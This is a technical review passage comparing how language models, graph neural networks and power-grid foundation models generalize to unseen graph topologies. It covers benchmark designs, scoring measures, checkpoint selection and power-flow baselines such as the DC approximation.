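An early test of language models on unseen graph structures came from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?*. Their benchmark, NLGift, tunes a model on one kind of synthetic graph problem and tests it on another. They used Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, with 500 training problems at a time. The main measure is the share of the possible gain that carries over:

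(score after tuning on other graphs − score without tuning) / (score after tuning on graphs like the test graphs − score without tuning)

A value of at least 0.8 counts as strong recovery. GPT-3.5 had these accuracies on shortest paths:

| | Graphs of 3–10 nodes (%) | Graphs of 11–25 nodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 69.2 | 32.6 |
| Tuned on 3–10 nodes | 83.4 | 49.2 |
| Tuned on 11–25 nodes | 85.4 | 65.0 |

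Going from small to large graphs, the model recovered (49.2 − 32.6) / (65.0 − 32.6) = 0.51 of the gain. Across both models and two tasks, recovery was strong in 2 of the 8 cases where graph size changed, both of them shortest-path tests that went from large graphs to small ones. Recovery was strong in 10 of the 16 cases where the random-graph generator or clustering changed, so changes in wiring mattered less than changes in size.

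Changing how the edges were described also lowered accuracy. Llama-2 scored 67.2% on connectivity after tuning on plain descriptions of edges. When the test described the edges as friendships between people, it scored 51.8%, about the same as without tuning. On real tasks with an underlying graph, such as answering questions that take several steps, tuning on synthetic graphs made results worse in 69% of cases.

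Newer small models do better. Podstawski (2026), in *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference*, tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to estimate twelve properties, including diameter and triangle count. The 1,200 training graphs had 20 to 30 nodes. The main measure is rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the graphs in the right order:

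| | Neighbour list, 20–30 nodes | Neighbour list, 140–150 nodes | Edge list, 20–30 nodes | Edge list, 140–150 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.755 | 0.975 | 0.658 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.984 | 0.749 | 0.975 | 0.647 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.987 | 0.847 | 0.977 | 0.596 |

Neighbour lists had a small advantage at the training size and a larger one on large graphs. This fits the idea that scattered edges are harder to combine in a longer text.

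Podstawski also trained the models on two families of random graphs and tested them on a third. With neighbour lists, the rank correlation stayed between 0.89 and 0.96, but R², the share of the variation that the estimates explain, fell from about 0.97 to between 0.47 and 0.80. With edge lists, R² fell to between 0.06 and 0.56. The models could often tell which of two graphs had the higher value of a property, even when they estimated the value itself poorly.

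The rank correlations probably overstate how well the models read the edges. Every prompt begins with the number of nodes n and the number of edges m. The average degree is 2m/n and the density is 2m/(n(n − 1)), so a model can compute two of the twelve properties without reading the edges, and several others tend to rise or fall with density. Podstawski does not report a simple regression on n and m as a baseline.

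### Reasoning models on larger graphs

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Rameshkumar and colleagues found that these models had almost solved the hard connectivity problems in NLGraph, an older benchmark. OpenAI's o3-mini gave a valid path in 99% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 96%, compared with 75% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

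Those problems are easier than they look because the graphs, though they have at least 26 nodes, are so dense that a path rarely needs more than two steps. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to determine the right first step. In NLGraph's hard problems, the average lookahead is at most about 1.8. The researchers generated new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and between 2 and 16 branches at the start.

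Every model's accuracy fell abruptly. For the reasoning models, the drop mostly came at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, and at shorter lookaheads when the graph had more branches. The reasoning models rarely ran out of tokens. In 15 of 20 cases where R1 wrongly answered that there was no path, it had overlooked a necessary edge partway along the route. It then usually searched the wrong branch correctly, so the failure was often in reading the list of edges.

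The developers haven't published the training data, so we can't tell which of these structures were new to the models. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that accuracy similarly declines with size, falling below 50% on graphs of more than 120 nodes.

Later models can handle much longer inputs. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists scores for breadth-first search on graphs of more than 128,000 tokens. Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 45.4%. The limits measured on o3-mini and R1 therefore may not apply to current models. But the tasks differ, so these scores don't show how newer models would do at a lookahead of 800.

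Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues' model, GREG, avoids the long list by giving a language model the names of the nodes but not the edges. A graph neural network followed by a graph transformer computes a vector for each node's position in the graph, and GREG adds these vectors to the language model's states. It allows attention between node names only when the nodes are at most three edges apart.

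The largest training graph had 440 nodes. GREG remained accurate on graphs of up to 2,000 nodes in tasks such as finding shortest paths, while the accuracy of models that read the edges as text fell sharply, even after tuning on the same kind of synthetic data. At 2,000 nodes, the text models exceeded their output limit. All the models, including GREG, got worse with size on tasks where the required length grows. The test graphs came from the same five random generators as the training graphs, so the comparison covers new sizes but not new kinds of topology. Each task had only 50 questions per size.

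### LSTM, transformer and graph encoders compared

There is very little direct evidence on whether recurrent networks, transformers or graph networks lose the least performance on unseen structures. Results from separate studies don't settle the question because the tasks, graphs and training data all differ. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema, 2025) tests all three on the same held-out data, but its graphs are the syntax trees of logical formulas.

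The task is to find truth values that make a formula true. For ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c), which means "not a, and at least one of b and c", setting a to false and b to true is one answer. The transformer and the LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory, read the formula as a list of symbols. The graph convolutional network reads it as a tree that links each operator to its arguments. One version of the transformer also receives each symbol's position in the tree. All the models use a transformer decoder to produce the answer.

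The training formulas had 5 to 35 symbols. These are the shares of correct answers on new formulas of the same lengths and on longer ones:

| Encoder | Training lengths (%) | Longer formulas (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary positions | 94.1 | 66.2 | 27.9 |
| Transformer, tree positions | 91.0 | 77.4 | 13.7 |
| Graph convolutional network | 87.0 | 72.3 | 14.7 |
| LSTM | 89.7 | 74.7 | 14.9 |

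The ordinary transformer had the best score at the training lengths and the worst on longer formulas. Giving it tree positions halved the drop in its score. But the LSTM, which had no access to the tree, dropped by about the same amount as the graph network, so something other than an explicit graph can also help. A random choice of truth values satisfies about half of the formulas, so all the scores on longer formulas are less impressive than they look.

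Langedijk and colleagues also removed one combination of symbols at a time from the training data, and no encoder was best on every combination. After they removed "not" applied to "or", no encoder could solve even ¬(a ∨ b). After they removed "not" applied to "and", the ordinary transformer failed on a simple example that the other three encoders solved. The LSTM did best on "not" applied to "exclusive or", while the graph network was unexpectedly weak on "and" applied to "exclusive or".

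The order of the symbols also caused errors. In the original data, the right branches of the formulas were usually larger than the left ones. Models trained on it lost at least 25% accuracy on mirrored formulas, although mirroring doesn't change the meaning of any operator in the data. Langedijk and colleagues balanced the trees before running their comparison. Their graph network would not have needed balanced trees, because it has no positional encodings and gives a formula and its mirror image the same output by construction.

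The comparison is not entirely even, because the transformers had about 1.8 million parameters, the LSTM 1.4 million and the graph network 0.9 million. Langedijk and colleagues also had good settings for the transformer from earlier work but searched less thoroughly for the other two, and some averages may cover only two training runs. The differences of about one point between the three smaller drops are therefore too small to rank those encoders. Syntax trees also have only one path between any two symbols, so even a clear ranking might not hold for power grids or computer networks, where alternative routes affect the answer.

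## How tests on unseen topologies are built and scored

How the test data differ from the training data can affect the result of a test on unseen topologies as much as the choice of model. When Gui and colleagues separated the training and test papers in a citation network of computer-science papers by publication year, accuracy fell by only about 2 points. On the same network, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, trained twelve methods on papers up to 2010 and tested them on papers from 2017 onwards. Every method lost at least 9.6 points.

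Most tests follow one of these designs:

| Design | What it holds fixed | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Train on small graphs, test on large ones (or the reverse) | The task and the source of the graphs | Average degree, class balance |
| Divide one graph's nodes by a structural property | The graph and the meaning of its features | Class balance, difficulty of the nodes |
| Generate graphs and vary one parameter | The generator's other parameters | Properties tied to that parameter, such as degree and density |
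| Train and test on every pair of settings | The test set, when comparing models trained on different settings | The same as for other generated graphs |
| Leave out a whole network | The task | Size, density, wiring and features together |

### Covariate and concept splits in GOOD

GOOD was the first graph benchmark to offer both a covariate shift and a concept shift for the same property of the same dataset. Gui and colleagues call such a property a domain, and it should be irrelevant to the right answer. For example, the number of atoms in a molecule should not determine whether it blocks HIV.

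A covariate split is made by sorting the graphs by domain and assigning different domains to training, validation and testing. In a concept split, every domain occurs in all three sets, but the association between domain and label changes from set to set, as it does for molecule size in the HIV dataset.

The benchmark also includes an in-distribution test, which uses held-out training data, and a random split with no shift. Each of the 17 choices of domain across the 11 datasets has three splits, for a total of 51.

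GOOD-Motif is the dataset designed for changes in wiring. Each graph joins one of three small motifs (a house, a cycle or a crane) to a base graph, which can be a wheel, tree, ladder, star or path. The model has to name the motif, and the splits change either the base graph or the size. These are the 2022 results for ordinary training on the splits that involve structure or size, averaged over 10 runs:

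| Dataset and domain | Covariate: in-distribution | Covariate: shifted | Drop | Concept: in-distribution | Concept: shifted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base graph | 92.6 | 68.7 | 23.9 | 92.0 | 81.4 | 10.6 |
| Motif, size | 92.3 | 51.7 | 40.5 | 91.7 | 70.8 | 21.0 |
| HIV molecules, size | 83.7 | 59.9 | 23.8 | 88.1 | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| Cora citations, degree | 72.3 | 56.3 | 16.0 | 68.7 | 60.5 | 8.2 |
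| arXiv citations, degree | 77.5 | 58.9 | 18.6 | 75.3 | 63.0 | 12.3 |

The HIV scores are ROC AUC, for which random ordering gives 50, and the others are accuracies.

The covariate drop is larger in four of the five rows, but the two columns of drops are not directly comparable. In the HIV concept split, size predicts the label in both training and the in-distribution test, so a model that uses this shortcut scores higher on that test. The in-distribution score is 88.1, compared with 80.9 on the random split. Measured from 80.9, the drop would be 17.6 points instead of 24.8.

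GOOD's covariate splits are still in use. For example, *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025) compares graph transformers with a message-passing network on four of them.

### Splitting one graph by the structure around its nodes

*Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* criticises GOOD for basing its splits mainly on node features, although two of those splits use node degree. The paper's own splits need only the edges, so they work on any graph. The method ranks the nodes by a structural property and divides them in order. The first half is in-distribution and is split at random into training (30% of all nodes), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets. The next 10% of nodes form a shifted validation set, and the last 40% form the shifted test set.

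The shifted validation set falls between the training and test nodes in the ranking, so it is less shifted than the test set. Making it larger leaves only more extreme nodes for testing, which increases the test set's shift.

The first ranking uses popularity, measured by PageRank, which is the share of time a random walker spends at a node if it usually follows edges but sometimes jumps to a random node. Training on the most popular nodes imitates a search engine that labels important pages first. The second ranking uses locality. The walker still follows edges, but when it jumps, it always returns to the same central node. The training nodes therefore lie around that node, like the pages a web crawler reaches first.

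The third ranking uses density, measured by the clustering coefficient

c = 2γ / (d(d − 1))

where d is the node's degree and γ is the number of edges among its neighbours. Training uses the nodes with the highest values. A simple graph neural network had these drops in accuracy across eight networks:

| Ranking | Average drop (points) | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 4.4 | 0.0 (CiteSeer) | 10.0 (AmazonComputer) |
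| Locality | 13.6 | 1.2 (CoauthorCS) | 30.9 (AmazonPhoto) |
| Density | 5.5 | 0.1 (OGB-Products) | 17.1 (CoraML) |

The locality drop may have causes other than unfamiliar wiring. In at least seven of the eight networks, neighbours tend to share a label, so the region around one node may contain few examples of classes that are common elsewhere. The density ranking puts very different nodes together in the test set. Nodes of degree one have a clustering coefficient of zero, and hubs are often near zero because few of their many neighbours are linked to each other.

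Splitting a single graph also exposes some of the test topology if the test nodes and their edges stay in the graph during training, because messages from the test nodes can then reach the training nodes. *GraphUniverse* found that good performance in this setting is a poor predictor of performance on new graphs.

### Twelve methods under four kinds of shift

Guo and colleagues tested several generations of methods in May 2026, including random-walk embeddings that use only the edges, standard message-passing networks and large pretrained graph models. In their degree test, each method trains on the 60% of nodes with the highest degree and is tested on the 20% with the lowest. GraphMAE, a model pretrained to reconstruct hidden node features, had the smallest average drop across six networks, at 6.75 points, and the random-walk methods had the largest.

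The drop depended heavily on the network. GraphSAGE, a standard message-passing model, lost 15.4 points on a network of sports products and 2.2 on one of history books. On a network of Amazon ratings, it scored 2.9 points higher on the low-degree nodes.

For molecules, Guo and colleagues compared random splits with scaffold splits, in which no molecule's core structure, or scaffold, occurs in both training and testing. The gap in ROC AUC between the two kinds of split ranged from 9.7 to 23.6 points on the BACE dataset and from 5.4 to 7.5 on Tox21. Each split has its own training molecules, so the gap is between two separately trained models, unlike the drops in the other tests.

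The fourth test uses knowledge graphs, in which nodes are entities and edges are facts about them. The methods trained on facts among 75% of the entities and were then tested on finding answers among the other 25%. The score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the right answer in the model's list. BGRL, another pretrained model, scored highest on one graph with 0.231 but only 0.088 on the other. OFA, which also had the smallest drop in the publication-year test, scored highest on the second graph with 0.186 but only 0.075 on the first. This test has no in-distribution score, so the results don't show how much the new entities lowered performance.

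The pretrained models may also have had an advantage, because the test entities may not have been new to them. The models' shared pretraining data included both knowledge graphs and the arXiv citation network, and Guo and colleagues guarantee only that the test entities are absent from the later training.

### Generated graphs and the train-by-test matrix

GraphUniverse draws each graph's size and average degree separately, so an experimenter can increase one without the other. Each community keeps its typical node features, degree level and tendency to link to particular other communities from graph to graph, so a label means the same thing in training and testing. How well a model withstood a shift depended on its architecture and on the training graphs' homophily, the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same community. A test that uses only one level of homophily in training could therefore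 give a misleading ranking. The generator is a form of block model, so it doesn't reproduce the higher-order structure of many real networks.

A train-by-test matrix shows how a model trained on each setting performs on every setting. *Going with the Flow* builds one for edge probabilities from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, with 200,000 random graphs for each combination of settings. The graphs are flow networks whose edges belong to different agents, and the model predicts each agent's Banzhaf value, which is the agent's average contribution to the maximum flow from a source to a sink.

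Models of all three architectures failed at all other densities when trained on complete graphs (p = 1.0). When trained on less dense graphs, EdgeConv and GINE, a version of GIN that reads edge features, worked on complete graphs, but graph attention networks did not. Their loss was often 10 to 100 times higher on denser graphs than on graphs of the density they were trained on. Training only at p = 0.5 and testing at p = 1.0 would have missed the failure of the models trained on complete graphs, while training only at p = 1.0 and testing at p = 0.5 would have made all three architectures look equally bad.

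The study attributes the failure to the simplicity of complete graphs, where every intermediate node is linked directly to both the source and the sink. The input features may also contribute, because the models receive each node's degree, and in complete graphs of a fixed size, every intermediate node has the same degree. Training then can't determine how the output should depend on degree, just as it couldn't separate the two weights in the edge-counting example.

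The matrix for graph size was also asymmetric, with better transfer from small graphs to large ones than the reverse. For the number of agents, transfer was better from many to few. Every model in this comparison has 20 outputs, and when a model is trained with five agents, the correct value for the other 15 outputs is always zero. According to the study, this padding may have influenced the pattern. The model's failure with 20 agents is therefore weak evidence about topology.

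The matrix covers only dense graphs. Even at p = 0.5, a node in a 50-node graph has outgoing edges to about half the other nodes, far more than a junction in a road network or power grid has.

### When one test set is harder than the other

A model can lose accuracy on the shifted test set simply because the set is harder. A train-by-test matrix makes it possible to check, because it includes a model trained on the same kind of graphs as the test set. Consider these invented accuracies:

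| | Tested on sparse graphs (%) | Tested on dense graphs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on sparse graphs | 90 | 70 |
| Trained on dense graphs | 68 | 72 |

The first model drops by 20 points, but on dense graphs it is only 2 points worse than the model trained on them. The other 18 points reflect the greater difficulty of dense graphs. The second model drops by only 4 points, yet on sparse graphs it is 22 points worse than the model trained there. In general,

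drop = (in-distribution score − score of a model trained on the test source) + (score of that model − out-of-distribution score)

The first bracket measures the difference in difficulty, and the second measures how much the shift worsens performance. For the second model, they are −18 and 22.

Degree splits need this check because low-degree nodes are often harder even without a shift. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues evaluated a pretrained model called GFT without applying a degree split to the training data. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, GFT was 14.6 points more accurate on the fifth of test nodes with the highest degree than on the fifth with the lowest. On a network of photography products, the gap was 3.6 points.

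### Choosing the checkpoint

The result also depends on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, the researcher tests. GOOD reports results for both the checkpoint that scores best on in-distribution validation data and the one that scores best on shifted validation data.

The second choice gave a better out-of-distribution score on 31 of the 34 shifted splits. The gain was usually less than 3 points, but on the HIV concept split by size, the score rose from 44.8, which is worse than random ordering, to 63.3. The drop on this split is therefore 43.3 or 24.8 points, depending only on which checkpoints the researchers keep.

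Validating on shifted data is legitimate if similar data will be available in practice, for example if an engineer preparing a model for a new network has labelled examples from a third network. If no such data will be available, the result is too optimistic. The structural-split study took the harder option of choosing checkpoints on in-distribution data and left its shifted validation set unused. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi instead require new patterns in the validation set for claims about unseen patterns.

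Choosing a checkpoint by its test-set score is harder to defend, but it happens in the related field of graph anomaly detection, which aims to find unusual nodes or graphs. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) reports that the UB-GOLD benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest test score. This raises the reported score even when all the checkpoints are equally good. With ten such checkpoints, if test scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will be about 3 points above the average.

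*The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026) reports results under both rules so that readers can compare them with earlier work, but uses only the validation-based result to estimate performance in use.

### Absolute drop, error ratio and reference scores

Suppose two models predict which links in a network will become congested, and a simple rule based on shortest paths does the same without any training. These accuracies are also invented:

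| | In-distribution (%) | Unseen topology (%) | Drop (points) | Error ratio | Difference from the rule on the unseen topology (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74 | 71 | 3 | 1.1 | −9 |
| Model B | 95 | 84 | 11 | 3.2 | +4 |
| Simple rule | 82 | 80 | 2 | 1.1 | 0 |

The error ratio is the error rate on the unseen topology divided by the in-distribution error rate. Model A looks robust by both its accuracy drop and its error ratio, but the simple rule is more accurate on both test sets, so Model A is not worth using. Model B's error rate more than triples on the unseen topology, but it is still the best choice there.

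The same problem appears in real data, in the BACE results. GraphSAGE had the smallest gap between random and scaffold splits, 9.7 points, but scored only 56.9 on new scaffolds. OFA had a gap of 17.3 points and the best score, 66.6. BGRL had the largest gap, 23.6 points, but its score of 61.7 was still higher than GraphSAGE's.

Reference scores also help when the scale of the answers changes. In the Banzhaf study, each graph's values add up to 1, so they average 0.2 with five agents and 0.05 with twenty. For small errors, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the same percentage error gives a loss 16 times smaller with twenty agents than with five. The study warns that its lower losses with more agents come from this scaling. Dividing each loss by the loss from giving every agent an equal share would make the figures easier to compare.

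*GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) scores models on its electronic-circuit tasks by dividing their squared error by the squared error from always predicting the average answer, so a score of 1 means that a model does no better than predicting the average. The common measure R² is 1 minus this ratio, so it is negative when a model does worse than predicting the average, as some models did on an unseen chip design in *CTS-Bench* (2026).

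R² also depends on how much the right answers vary. A mean squared error of 1 gives an R² of 0.9 if the answers have a variance of 10, but only 0.2 if they have a variance of 1.25. R² can therefore fall sharply on a test network whose answers vary less, even if the errors are no larger, so it helps to report the error in its original units too.

Another useful baseline is a model that doesn't use the edges. GraphBench includes two, one of which is an ordinary neural network that processes each node separately. One task is to predict how much engagement users' future posts will receive on the social network Bluesky. The test graph is denser than the training graph because links accumulate over time. With links based on quoted posts, the ordinary network had an average error of 0.784, compared with 0.781 for one graph network (GCN+) and 0.734 for another (GatedGCN+). GCN+ gained almost nothing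 from the edges, so a small drop in its performance on a new topology would be weak evidence that it had learned to use graph structure.

The same caution applies to one of Guo and colleagues' robustness tests. After they randomly deleted half the edges of four networks, a graph attention network lost only 1.5 points on average. The nodes in these networks also carry text, and the model may have been able to make most predictions from the text alone.

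### Random seeds and held-out networks

Repeating training with different random seeds shows how much the result depends on randomness in training. GraphSAGE's negative drop on the Amazon ratings comes from five runs, which averaged 41.3% accuracy in distribution and 44.2% on the low-degree nodes. The second score has a standard deviation of 3.0 points, about as large as the difference between the averages, so this is weak evidence that the low-degree nodes are easier. Since each run produces both scores, researchers can calculate the drop for each run and report the spread of those drops, which is more informative than two separate standard deviations.

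Results depend on the choice of network, which repeating a test with different random seeds doesn't measure. In the structural-split study, the drops from the locality shift had a standard deviation of 11.6 points across the eight networks. Locality was the most severe shift across the eight networks together, but on CoauthorCS alone it was the mildest, with a drop of 1.2 points compared with 3.1 for popularity and 4.9 for density.

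Tests that hold out a whole network are especially prone to this problem. A held-out network with 50,000 nodes can give a precise estimate of the drop on that network, but it is still only one network. CTS-Bench held out a single chip design that was much smaller than the training designs, so its result can't separate the effect of size from that of wiring. CTS-Bench recommends more varied designs for future benchmarks.

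When several networks are available, each can be the test network in turn while the others provide training data. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* uses a similar rotation for types of anomaly and averages the results. The performance drop on each network is also worth reporting, because an operator with an unusual network needs to know the worst case as well as the average.

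## Power grids: tests on changed and unseen networks

A power grid's topology changes whenever a line fails, an operator opens a switch or a company builds a new connection. In tests from 2025 and 2026, learned models often stayed useful when a grid they had trained on lost a line, but they usually did worse when the grid gained one. On grids they had not trained on, they were often less accurate than a simple formula that needs no training.

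### Power flow and the DC approximation

In a power grid, the nodes are buses, where lines, generators and loads meet, and the edges are lines and transformers. Each bus has a voltage magnitude, a voltage angle (the timing of its alternating voltage relative to a reference bus), and a net supply of active and reactive power. Active power does useful work, while reactive power oscillates between source and load. The engineer knows both powers at a load bus and needs to find the voltage magnitude and angle. At a generator bus, the known values are the active power and the voltage magnitude. One other bus, the slack bus, makes up any difference between supply and demand.

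The power flow problem is to find the unknown values that make power balance at every bus. For active power at bus i, this means

p_i = |v_i| Σ |v_j| (G_ij cos(θ_i − θ_j) + B_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j))

where the sum runs over all buses j. Reactive power has a similar equation. G and B are the two parts of the admittance matrix, which describes how easily current flows between buses. Its entry for two different buses is zero if no line joins them, so the wiring is part of the equations. The usual solver, Newton–Raphson, starts from a guess and corrects it until the mismatch (the difference between the two sides) is tiny.

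Operators may need thousands of solutions every five minutes to check what would happen if various pieces of equipment failed (Rivera, Bhagavathula et al., *PF∆*, 2025). This is the main reason for wanting a faster, learned solver, so the solver has to handle changed wiring. Suppose three identical lines join three buses in a triangle, and bus 1 sends 3 units of power to bus 2. Two units take the direct line and one goes through bus 3. If the direct line fails, all 3 units go through bus 3, and the angle difference between buses 1 and 2 triples. A model that ignored the failure would be badly wrong, even though supply and demand at every bus stayed the same.

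Operators already have a fast alternative, the DC approximation. Despite its name, it describes alternating-current grids. It sets every voltage magnitude to its standard value, ignores the resistance of the lines and assumes that angle differences are small. The flow along a line is then proportional to the angle difference between its ends, and the whole problem becomes

p = Bθ, so θ = B⁻¹p

Here B contains only the lines' susceptances (how easily each one carries power) and leaves out the slack bus. The approximation can be inaccurate, but it always uses the current wiring and needs no training data, which makes it a natural baseline for learned models on an unseen grid.

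### Lost components and other grid sizes in PF∆

PF∆ is a benchmark of 859,800 solved cases on six standard test grids with 14 to 2,000 buses. The loads and generator outputs vary, and each case has up to two outages, each of which removes a line or a generator. Losing a generator doesn't change the wiring, so the outage scores mix the effects of changed wiring and lost generators. Some tasks test models on more outages than they trained with, and others test them on different grids.

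Rivera and colleagues score models by their average mismatch per bus, in per unit (multiples of a standard amount of power). These are the results on the 118-bus grid for two graph neural networks:

| Model | Training cases | No outage | One outage | Two outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANOS-PF | No outages | 0.027 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| CANOS-PF | Up to one outage | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.077 |
| CANOS-PF | Up to two outages | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.063 |
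| PowerFlowNet | No outages | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| PowerFlowNet | Up to one outage | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| PowerFlowNet | Up to two outages | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

When CANOS-PF trained only on the intact grid, a single outage increased its mismatch 26-fold, and it did worse than PowerFlowNet. Adding single outages to the training data cut that mismatch by more than 90% and also helped with double outages, which were absent from training. Every training set had 54,000 cases, so the improvement came from more varied cases, not extra data.

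Testing on a different grid increased the error far more. The next table gives the mismatch on intact grids for models trained on the 118-bus grid with up to two outages. GNS-S, a third graph neural network, repeatedly corrects the power imbalance in its own predictions.

| Model | 57 buses | 118 buses (training grid) | 500 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANOS-PF | 1.7 | 0.040 | 23 |
| PowerFlowNet | 2.3 | 0.34 | 83 |
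| GNS-S | 33 | 0.35 | 24 |

CANOS-PF was about nine times better than GNS-S on the training grid but no better on the 500-bus grid. A mismatch of 23 per unit at a typical bus makes the prediction useless, because it is larger than the 22.5 per unit that the slack bus of the 118-bus grid supplies on average. Predictions were also poor on the smaller grid, so size alone can't explain the failure.

However, mismatch exaggerates small voltage errors. On a line with a reactance of 0.05 per unit, an error of 1° in the angle difference changes the flow by about 0.35 per unit. In *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction*, Okoyomon, Yaniv and Goebel (2025) simulated a meter accurate to within 1% and 1°. Its readings had about six times the mismatch of any of their learned models on familiar grids. A large mismatch therefore means that a prediction breaks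 the power balance, but it doesn't measure how wrong the voltages are. Rivera and colleagues compare the models with Newton–Raphson, which reaches a mismatch of about 0.00001 or less when it converges, but not with the DC approximation.

### Removing, adding and lengthening lines

*Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) tests three foundation models, which are pretrained on many grids for use on others, and includes a comparison with DC. GENCO predicts power flow. LUMINA and GridSFM predict optimal power flow, the cheapest generator outputs (the dispatch) that meet demand within the grid's limits. The tests cover changes to the lines of a training grid, loads beyond the training range, and unseen grids.

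On the first axis, Jolotia and Pareek removed up to five lines or added one, and kept the loads constant. They used only cases in which the changed grid still had a valid solution.

| Model and grid | Measure | After removing lines | After adding a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENCO, fine-tuned, 118 buses | Power mismatch near the change | Up to 5.5 times higher | Up to 20 times higher |
| LUMINA, 118 buses | Error in the dispatch | Up to 3.5 times higher | As high as DC's |
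| GridSFM, 2,000 buses | Violation of nearby generators' reactive limits, as a share of their range | Below 10% | From 23% to 482% |

Fine-tuned GENCO still beat DC in all these cases, even with a 20-fold rise in error. Without fine-tuning, it was worse than DC in all of them. More fine-tuning data from the 118-bus grid steadily reduced its error on the original grid, but on the grids with an added line the improvement stopped at 10,000 solved cases. With 250,000 cases, the error after adding a line was still more than ten times the error on the original grid. This fits Yehudai and colleagues' argument that more graphs from the training source don't necessarily help with patterns the source never produces.

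Jolotia and Pareek also made 12 lines of the 118-bus grid m times longer. Fine-tuned GENCO had 7.6 times less error than DC at the original length, about the same error at m = 5, and more than twice DC's error at m = 10. LUMINA went from five times better than DC at the original length to 1.8 times worse at m = 6. Its inputs don't include the lines' resistance, reactance or capacity, so its predictions are the same at every length while the correct answer changes. Training can't fix this unless the inputs change. GridSFM's inputs do include these values, and its dispatch error never exceeded DC's. But on the 2,000-bus grid at m = 8, a power flow solver starting from its predictions converged in only 70% of cases.

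### Why an added line can be harder than a lost one

Jolotia and Pareek explain the difference with a convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. Suppose two buses are joined by two lines, each with a susceptance of 1. The matrix B is then the single number 2. Removing one line gives 1, so weighted averages of the training examples lie between 1 and 2. Adding a third line gives 3, which is outside this range.

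Sending one unit of power between the buses requires an angle difference of 1/B, which is 1 with one line, 1/2 with two and 1/3 with three. A model that fitted a straight line through the first two answers would make only a modest error between them, predicting 0.75 instead of 0.67 at B = 1.5. At B = 3, it would predict an angle difference of zero instead of 1/3, which would mean that no power flows.

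The same reasoning applies to a full grid. For any set of angles θ, θᵀBθ is the sum, over all lines, of the line's susceptance times the squared angle difference between its ends. Removing lines can't increase this sum, and neither can averaging several grids with lines removed. Adding a line increases it whenever the angles at the line's ends differ, so the new grid's matrix can't be an average of the matrices for the original grid and its outages.

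GENCO's training data also vary each line's parameters by up to 20%. In the two-line example, this extends the range to at most 2.5, still below 3. If the new line joins two buses that had no direct link before, varying the parameters doesn't help, because the entry for that pair is zero in every training matrix.

Lengthening 12 lines at once also takes the network outside the convex hull of the training cases, even though it only weakens the lines. If each training case has at most one line out, averaging the cases can weaken all 12 lines by at most one twelfth each. This is equivalent to making each line 1.09 times longer, whereas the test made them 5 or 10 times longer.

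A network can still succeed outside the hull, as the edge-counting network does with the right weights. The argument also doesn't explain why GridSFM handled removals well. GridSFM trained only on intact grids with fixed line parameters, so each training grid contributes a single matrix, and removals lie outside the hull there too. Finally, the argument uses the DC equations, which Jolotia and Pareek say are only a rough guide to the full problem.

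### Grids absent from training

For the third axis, Jolotia and Pareek compared each unseen grid with a model's training grids on five properties: the number of buses, the ratio of resistance to reactance, the number of loops per bus, the depth of the grid, and the condition number of B (roughly, how much a small change in power can change the angles). They called a grid "near" if all five values fell within the training range, and "far" if any fell more than 25% outside it or if the grid came from an unfamiliar family.

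On a training grid, LUMINA's dispatch was five times more accurate than DC's. On a near grid, it was 17 times less accurate than DC's, and a power flow solver starting from LUMINA's answers converged in only 22% of cases. GridSFM did better than LUMINA. Its dispatch error stayed close to its training-grid value on grids slightly outside its training range, but was ten times DC's on a far grid. Without fine-tuning, GENCO was worse than DC on every grid, including one from its training set, so little can be inferred from its results about the effect of an unseen grid.

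LUMINA's result comes from a single near grid and may not be typical, but it shows that a grid with familiar properties can still cause a serious failure. Five summary numbers can't determine B⁻¹, which depends on where every line runs and how strong it is.

Higher load can make a model fail even when the wiring hasn't changed. On a grid it had trained on, LUMINA went from 2.5 times better than DC to 16 times worse as the load rose towards the grid's limit. GridSFM, which had trained on a wider range of loads, remained better than DC up to the limit. A new grid may well run closer to its limits than the training grids did, so part of the error there could come from load rather than topology.

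### Failures without warning

Newton–Raphson checks its answer against the equations and reports when it can't find a solution, whereas a neural network produces an output whether or not that output makes sense. GridSFM still gave answers when the load was 10% above the limit and no valid solution existed.

Some checks don't require the correct answer, but they don't always reveal a failure. LUMINA's power mismatch on the 118-bus grid was 136 MW at the original line lengths and didn't change as the lines grew longer and its dispatch got worse, so an operator couldn't have used it to detect the failure. With GridSFM, the error in generation cost stayed at 1.1% after the line was added, while the violation of reactive limits reached 482%.

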